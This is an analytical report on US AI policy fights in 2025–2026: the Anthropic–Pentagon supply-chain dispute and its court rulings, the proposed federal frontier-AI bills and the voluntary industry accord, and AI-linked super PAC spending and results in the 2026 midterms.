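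Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the September call, but that doesn't show that they accept every part of the later plan. In early December Altman and Brockman published their own call for standards to keep people "in control of the future", according to Transformer.

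The charge of regulatory capture has some force, because fixed costs favour the leading companies. If assessments and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $100 million to spend would lose a fifth of its budget. But the waiting period Anthropic asked for would apply mainly to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, often Anthropic first, and competitors could use those months to catch up.

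Sacks had a more specific complaint about a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. The bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If a company training with 10^24 calculations increased its computing 4.1-fold a year, the rate Andreessen Horowitz had cited against SB 1047, it would pass that threshold in about 20 months. The bill would therefore probably come to cover more companies than today's leaders. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most startups adapt other companies' models and never train anything so large.

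Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought Anthropic had put its business interests first. He argued that the draft fell well short of the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If he is right, Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's motives has some basis, though not for the reason Sacks gave. A company can also serve its own interests by getting Congress to pass a mild law before someone writes a strict one.

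### Three bills and a voluntary accord

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*, written for Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

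| Bill | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Approval needed before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

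Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let CAISI limit growth in a model's capabilities or in the resources used to develop it. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, by which time several generations of models could have been released and replaced.

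In Transformer's view, the MONITOR Act would turn the administration's current approach into law. The tech right can hardly call the bill an unprecedented threat when a president it supports already does something similar, and Schiff's bill would at least rest on a public statute.

The White House has preferred to rely on promises from AI companies. On September 29 Trump met technology executives, several of whom signed a safety accord. The signatories agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, while the White House considered making the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Compton (2026) reported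 in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents.

To oversee the accord, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force gave itself 120 days from mid-October to settle how the government should handle the technology. It told companies to report incidents promptly, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

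In December the task force added deadlines. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A year after California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, the largest companies were promising audits to a Republican president, but they faced no legal penalty for breaking that promise.

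### Has the alliance held?

The tech right and the populist right still support the same president, but they have not agreed on AI since the moratorium failed. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described the push as a response to panic about the technology. The next day a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter demanding binding federal standards and the preservation of strong state laws. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026), whose signatories included the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that promotes marriage, Public Citizen, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. These groups agree on little else, and they have no AI business to protect from competitors.

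The tech right's biggest defeat, however, seems to have come from officials worried about hackers, not from populists. Some of those officials might agree with the tech right about everything else. The June order gave the leading role to an intelligence agency, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under a law meant for national security. The populist right had been asking for protection of children and jobs, and neither was the reason for holding back Mythos.

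The tech right also still has influence. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Most Republicans in Congress have avoided the new bills. Maloy is the only Republican backing the SAFE AI Act, and Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined her revised version. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has proposed a compromise in an essay for Transformer, arguing that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

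The new Congress will test the alliance harder. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members of Congress to want heavy regulation but to face a likely veto from Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. The midterms should leave Democrats with roughly 255 seats, so even if they all voted to override, they would need about 35 Republicans to defy Trump.

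## Why did the Trump administration and Anthropic clash?

The immediate cause of the clash was a contract dispute in which Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon would not accept any limit beyond the law. Relations were already poor because Anthropic had opposed the administration over state AI laws. Between October 2025 and February 2026, officials accused the company of regulatory capture, called it "woke" and mocked its "effective altruism". The effective altruist label describes Anthropic's origins fairly well, but the claim of regulatory capture has limited support, and "woke" explains almost nothing about the dispute.

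### Sacks against Clark

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech published in October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the technology his company builds (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also said that Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of knowing that it was a tool, and that AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

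Clark also called himself an optimist and did not endorse a particular bill. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But he added that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Clark on X of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) summed up the charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* as a claim that talk of AI safety was just one company's commercial tactic. Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

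Clark's remark about a crisis gave some support to Sacks's charge, since Clark treated public alarm as an opening for stronger rules. But the rest of the speech fits the charge badly, because a company that wanted to frighten politicians into protecting its market would have more to gain from licences than from a duty to publish its own data.

Dario Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed to a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and Claude's use on classified networks. Anthropic had also praised Trump's AI Action Plan. Amodei said the company had opposed only one provision of Trump's 2025 budget bill, the failed moratorium on state AI laws.

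On December 4, Amodei went to Washington to mend relations and met administration officials and senators of both parties (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the contract talks, Anthropic's leaders told him the same day that the military would have to phone the company for permission to cross one of its red lines.

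### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, arguing that Congress had written surveillance law before AI could combine so much information about people, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

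The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. This argument is serious because a general can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through, and a company answers to its owners, not to voters. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include an "any lawful use" clause, under a heading in which he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism".

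Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both a danger to national security and essential.

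Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" run by "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

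Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use of Claude. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

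### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to be filed in the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Pentagon purchasing law, first passed in 2010 | Federal supply-chain law of 2018 |
| Who poses a "risk" | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
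| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the government's measures in March and found in August that they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. Michael had written in a memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin took as direct evidence of retaliation. Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Claude had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance. By August the government had also largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts or change a copy of Claude once it is running on the military's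 systems.

In April, the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation. The court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal in its order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority in the September ruling accepted that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch", but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military can't use old versions for ever. The majority considered it irrelevant whether Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

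The different definitions explain much of the conflict between the rulings, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about motive. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which are full of attacks on Anthropic's ideology, while the Washington court was reviewing the formal exclusion. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop military suppliers from using it in their own businesses, such as in the accounts department of a company that sells boots to the army.

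The government's conduct also casts doubt on its fear of sabotage. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Two months later, the Commerce Department forced a newer version off the market.

Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would, because it had reversed three similar rulings since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Congress might settle the issue for future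 companies. In July, a defence bill included language against labelling an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Competitors took the work, and some of their employees objected

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. In a memo published by The Information, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater" and that Anthropic was suffering partly because it had not supported Trump. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026)). In September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*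 (2026)).

Employees were less willing to go along. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in Washington in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Google's management did not change course in response to the briefs or to its own staff's letter against classified work.

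Anthropic's support in the Washington case seems to have extended beyond groups that might be called "woke". Its supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, and Chamber of Progress, which had fought SB 1047. John O'Farrell, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who had backed Harris, joined a brief by investors. The only outside brief supporting the government came from a fellow at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. In October, 17 former officials from both parties asked the judges to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) in DefenseScoop. Many of these groups had their own reasons to worry, since other contractors that refused a term could face the same penalty.

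### Do the rules Anthropic backs hurt smaller companies?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is the easiest of the three to check, because the rules are public.

| Measure | Anthropic's position | Effect on smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as amended | Benefits probably outweighed costs | Exempt unless training a model cost over $100 million, or fine-tuning one cost $10 million |
| SB 53 | Endorsed | Fullest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
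| Moratorium on state AI laws | Opposed | Its defeat left them facing different rules in different states |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | Circulated it in Congress | Low computing threshold could cover more of them over time |

Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue exemption to protect startups, which are among its most important customers. His description of the law as applying only to the largest companies is nearly right, but smaller companies that train frontier models must still report serious incidents.

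Sacks's argument is stronger on the moratorium. Fifty sets of rules cost a startup proportionally more than they cost Anthropic, which can afford lawyers in every state. Amodei replied that he preferred a single national standard but objected to blocking state laws without replacing them. The October 2026 draft, which Anthropic wrote a year after Sacks's accusation, is the only measure in the table that might eventually impose frontier rules on much smaller developers.

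Anthropic tries to shape the law, and its employees have funded campaigns for supporters of AI safety rules. But the two California bills would have cost Anthropic more than any startup. Its conduct towards the Pentagon is also hard to explain as a commercial tactic. The company told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had reason to give a high figure, and its stand may have won it some customers, but a company interested only in sales would probably have signed.

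### How close is Anthropic to effective altruism?

Anthropic has had ties to the effective altruism (EA) movement since its founding. Its early investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, and its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to the former head of EA's largest funder. In 2023 Anthropic named five trustees to a body with the power to choose some of the company's directors. One trustee ran the American arm of Effective Ventures, and another had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that developed alongside the movement.

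These ties have weakened as the company has grown. FTX's administrators sold its stake in the company in 2024, and Amazon and Google have invested far more than the early donors did. Daniela Amodei has said that she doesn't identify with the terminology. That is believable as a description of her views, but it doesn't change who founded, funded and advised the company.

Anthropic's connection to effective altruism explains its worry about catastrophic AI better than its quarrel with Hegseth. The movement has no doctrine on military contracts. Google employees objected to military AI in 2018, and civil-liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance for much longer, independently of effective altruism.

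The word "woke" fits even less well, because neither of the uses Anthropic refused to allow has anything to do with race, gender or diversity programmes. Trump seems to have used it to mean that the company was on the other side politically. Whether Claude's answers lean left is a separate question, on which Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The study found Anthropic's main model less biased than most of its large competitors' models.

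### A politically cheap target

Sacks attacked effective altruists more often than the populist right, although populists want tighter restrictions on AI and had helped to defeat the moratorium. Leicht argues in *The Devil You Know* that this is because there are "no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators", so nobody in the party takes offence. If Sacks had dismissed worries about jobs or children's mental health in the same tone, he would have started a fight with powerful Republicans.

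Leicht, a writer on AI politics who wanted the tech right and safety advocates to make a deal, also blames old feuds within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes. His theory fits the aftermath of the moratorium well, since Sacks targeted Anthropic even though many prominent Republicans had opposed the measure. It explains less about the Pentagon dispute, which began over a contract and would probably have happened without any political strategy. It may still explain Hegseth's choice of words, because he could insult effective altruists without offending Republican senators.

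### The safety camp's complaint

On November 18, 2026, critics with almost the opposite complaint issued a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February, the month it defied Hegseth, to drop its promise to pause development unilaterally if the risks grew too great. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

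A statement that both accelerationists and safety researchers can endorse probably hides large disagreements. Someone who wants AI development to stop and someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can agree that Anthropic is a hypocrite. But the central accusation has substance. Anthropic's models ranked at or near the top that month, and Clark had described AI's growing role in designing its successors as a reason for fear while his company was building such systems.

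Anthropic's defenders in the safety camp argue that a cautious company at the frontier can influence the others, and that if it paused alone, competitors would just take the lead. Amodei's proposals to limit the whole industry's pace by law follow the same reasoning, since they would slow Anthropic down only if its competitors had to slow down too. Sacks sees such proposals as a way to hold competitors back, while many safety advocates doubt that Anthropic would ever slow down unless the law required it.

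## What did the industry's money achieve in the 2026 elections?

AI money probably helped to defeat one congressional candidate in 2026, Alex Bores, who lost a New York primary to another supporter of AI safety. It is hard to find another result that the money changed. In November's contested races, the Democrats whom the two main AI networks backed won and nearly all the Republicans they backed lost, whether the donors wanted light or strict regulation. Voters were angry about data centres, but there is little evidence that this decided many seats.

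### Two networks, with a committee for each party

Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single federal AI law, got more than 90% of its reported money from three sources. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million together. The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's group of super PACs, and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker.

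Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the network's April statement that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The super PACs' filings account for only about $81 million. The rest may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, but outsiders can't check this.

Public First, which wants binding rules on frontier developers, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads its Republican committee, Defending Our Values (Citation Needed's *Public First*). Both committees depend on a nonprofit, Public First Action, to which Anthropic has given $40 million, according to Gage.

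That $40 million doesn't measure election spending, because Anthropic gave its first $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections (Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*). The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a nonprofit that pays for its educational work with Anthropic's money can spend more of its other money on candidates. In June the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million in all (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). It supplied about three-quarters of what Jobs and Democracy had raised by the end of September, based on figures in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), so voters can't tell who ultimately paid for most of that group's advertisements.

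Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to punish politicians close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance takes money from AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Harris's 2024 campaign. Both groups are concerned with who controls AI rather than how dangerous it is. Transformer's tracker nevertheless groups them with Public First as "pro-safety", although Public First relies on an AI company's support.

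### What the advertisements talked about

Most voters who saw these groups' advertisements would not have guessed that the groups were connected to AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams "fought back against MAGA", and voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) found that by April, AI-linked committees with bland names had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven Texas candidates, on advertisements that did not mention AI. These committees included some from both networks.

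The approach makes sense for a sponsor whose cause is unpopular, but a win is then little evidence of what voters think about AI policy. Someone who voted for McAdams because he had opposed Trump was not endorsing the preemption of state AI laws.

The payments were also hard to trace. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission had sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies. Both companies had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

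Candidates, by contrast, talked about technology a great deal, mostly to attack it. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones that used what it calls tech accountability messages. The group campaigns against large technology companies and wanted Democrats to use these messages. The report's search terms included "surveillance" and "online safety", so the count covers much more than AI. The report also says Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024, but the search it describes went back only to July 2026. Federal filings can't be used to check that claim, because they list sums and candidates but not what an advertisement said.

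### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future made Bores its main target because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He was running in the 12th congressional district in central Manhattan, where the Democratic primary winner was almost certain to take the seat. An early advertisement against him warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026). A defeat could also frighten other legislators. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes this as Fairshake's method, which is to build up a huge fund, punish a few opponents and reward allies in both parties.

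Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million for him. The combined sum is more than a third of what their two networks spent on all federal races in the cycle. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, though it spent little more than half as much as its opponents. It is less clear that its advertisements caused his defeat, since the candidates differed in many ways besides AI and more of the AI money supported Bores. Leading the Future also gained little on policy, because the winner had campaigned on the same issue.

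If the industry's spending was meant to frighten Congress, it did little to deter the members who put forward three strict AI bills by December. Other members may have kept quiet out of fear, but there would be no record of that.

After the primary, the networks grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that they had spent $50.7 million in primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future (2026) reported to the FEC that it had $51.1 million on hand at the end of March. It finished the cycle with just over $20 million, so it could have spent much more in November.

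### Checking the totals against filings

On November 6 Gage put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million of that, and safety and anti-industry groups spent $44.4 million. Gage runs an advocacy group, the Higher Ground Institute, but took the figures from Transformer's tracker, which uses FEC data. Pro-industry spending is higher in later filings.

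| Figure | Advocacy group's count | Count from federal filings |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-industry spending | $27.9 million (Higher Ground, November 6) | $37.6 million by Leading the Future's network alone |
| The network's spending for Senator Darline Graham | $3.2 million (Higher Ground, November 6) | $5.2 million |
| Money raised for AI politics | Over $237 million (Tech Oversight, June) | About $110 million by the two networks' super PACs |
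| Public First's winning Democrats | Four, including Scott Wiener | Three, with no spending on Wiener |

Late reports may explain part of the $10 million gap in the first row. The rest may come from the choice of committees, since the tracker follows a selected list (Transformer's *About This Tracker*). Based on the later figures, the pro-industry side no longer looks heavily outspent. Public First's two committees had reported $26.4 million by December 1.

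The gap in fundraising is harder to judge. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) covers 17 committees and uses tax records and other public sources as well as FEC data, so its total may be right for that wider group. But the total doesn't measure how much money reached elections, and the same page put spending at $54 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a figure between the two, more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits.

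Even the largest of these sums is small by the standards of 2026. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026), written after the post-election reports fell due on December 3, reports that Trump's super PAC spent about $471 million, including more than $170 million in the last three weeks. The $471 million total is about 12 times what Leading the Future's network spent, and Republicans still lost Congress.

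### How their candidates did in November

According to Gage, Leading the Future lost every competitive general election it entered, while the Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. The table lists the candidates Gage names, except Wiener and those in safe seats. The sums come from the filings, and for several candidates the money was spent on a primary.

| Candidate | Race | Network | Spending | Result |
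|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $5.2 million | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1 | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25 | Leading the Future | Under $1 million | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8 | Public First | $599,000 against his opponent | Won |
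| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7 | Public First | $570,000 | Won |
| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7 | Public First | $263,000 | Won |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35 | Public First | $1.49 million | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2 | Public First | $960,000 | Lost |
| Alexandra Mealer (R) | Texas 9 | Public First | $905,000 | Lost |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25 | Public First | $857,000 | Lost |
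| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 | Won |

A candidate's party predicts 11 of these 12 results, all but Ricketts's. The network backing a candidate is a much weaker predictor. Leading the Future's candidates won one race and lost three, and Public First's won four and lost four. In Florida's 25th district, the industry-backed Democrat beat the Republican backed by the safety camp.

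Leading the Future did suffer three defeats, but whether it "lost all three" depends on how one counts. White (2026) points out in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the group's money for Buckhout went into her primary, and Gage lists Moskowitz separately from the safe seats but doesn't count his race as competitive.

Public First's record with Republicans also depends on which candidates are counted. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the committee spent about a third of its $7.9 million on Celeste Maloy in Utah, Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and John Cowan, all of whom Gage leaves out. If all three won, Public First's Republicans would have won four races and lost four.

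### Why a win rate can mislead

If a group backs 20 candidates in safe seats and three in competitive races, and all three lose, it can truthfully report that 87% of its candidates won. But if it spent $100,000 on each safe seat and $2 million on each competitive race, only a quarter of its money backed winners. Neither figure measures whether the spending changed anything, because the 20 safe-seat candidates would have won without it.

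A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side had won all 74 races in which it was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates.

White thinks these committees give to safe candidates to buy or reward loyalty as well as to improve their win rates. A member from a safe seat has the same vote on preemption as one who barely won, so Leading the Future's donations may influence Congress in ways that election results don't show.

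A perfect record can mislead in the same way. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's, which Gage reports as 11 for 11. Both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record covers ten candidates, nine of them Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. If each candidate had an 80% chance of losing without the groups' spending, and the races were independent, all ten would lose about one time in nine. A national swing affects many races at once, which makes ten losses even more likely. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the swing are hard to separate.

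The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat is the best evidence that the anti-industry groups changed a result, because a swing against Republicans can't explain it. But it was one race, and it was still too close to call the morning after the election.

### The Democratic wave

The Republicans that Leading the Future backed in close races lost, but so did nearly all those backed by other groups. Spending by the parties' main groups gives an idea of how AI-backed Republicans would have done without the industry's money. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which covers filings up to November 13, calculates the share of each group's general-election money that backed the winner. That share was 3% or 4% for the leading Republican groups in House and Senate races, and 91% and 100% for their Democratic equivalents. Musk's America PAC spent $86.7 million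 in races with a declared winner, and about 1% of it backed that winner.

PaidForPolitics also found that the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. Donors prefer candidates who are already likely to win, so this doesn't show that money wins elections. Husted's defeat shows the limits of money more clearly, because he lost to Sherrod Brown even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate.

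### Was it a data-centre election?

Many commentators saw the result as a rebuke to technology companies and billionaires, including Curi (2026) in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*. An NBC exit poll, which Gage cites, found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last at 1%. Cygnal's founder gave this figure on a panel that Mills (2026) describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

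Both polls may be right, because a voter worried about electricity bills could call data centres a major factor in one and name the cost of living as the main reason in the other. A lifelong Democrat could also call data centres crucial without ever having considered voting Republican. The NBC figure is good evidence that people cared about data centres, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many changed their vote because of them.

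The 41 local ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion, because people voted on data centres directly rather than for a party. The side opposing development won 40 of them, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. The votes took place in ten states, with nearly 20 in Ohio.

Such votes probably happen mostly where opponents are already organised, so the 41 places may not be typical. But a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of November's voters were also opposed. They objected to a building near their homes, with its noise and demand for power. That does not imply support for safety tests on frontier models, although politicians may treat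 it as if it does.

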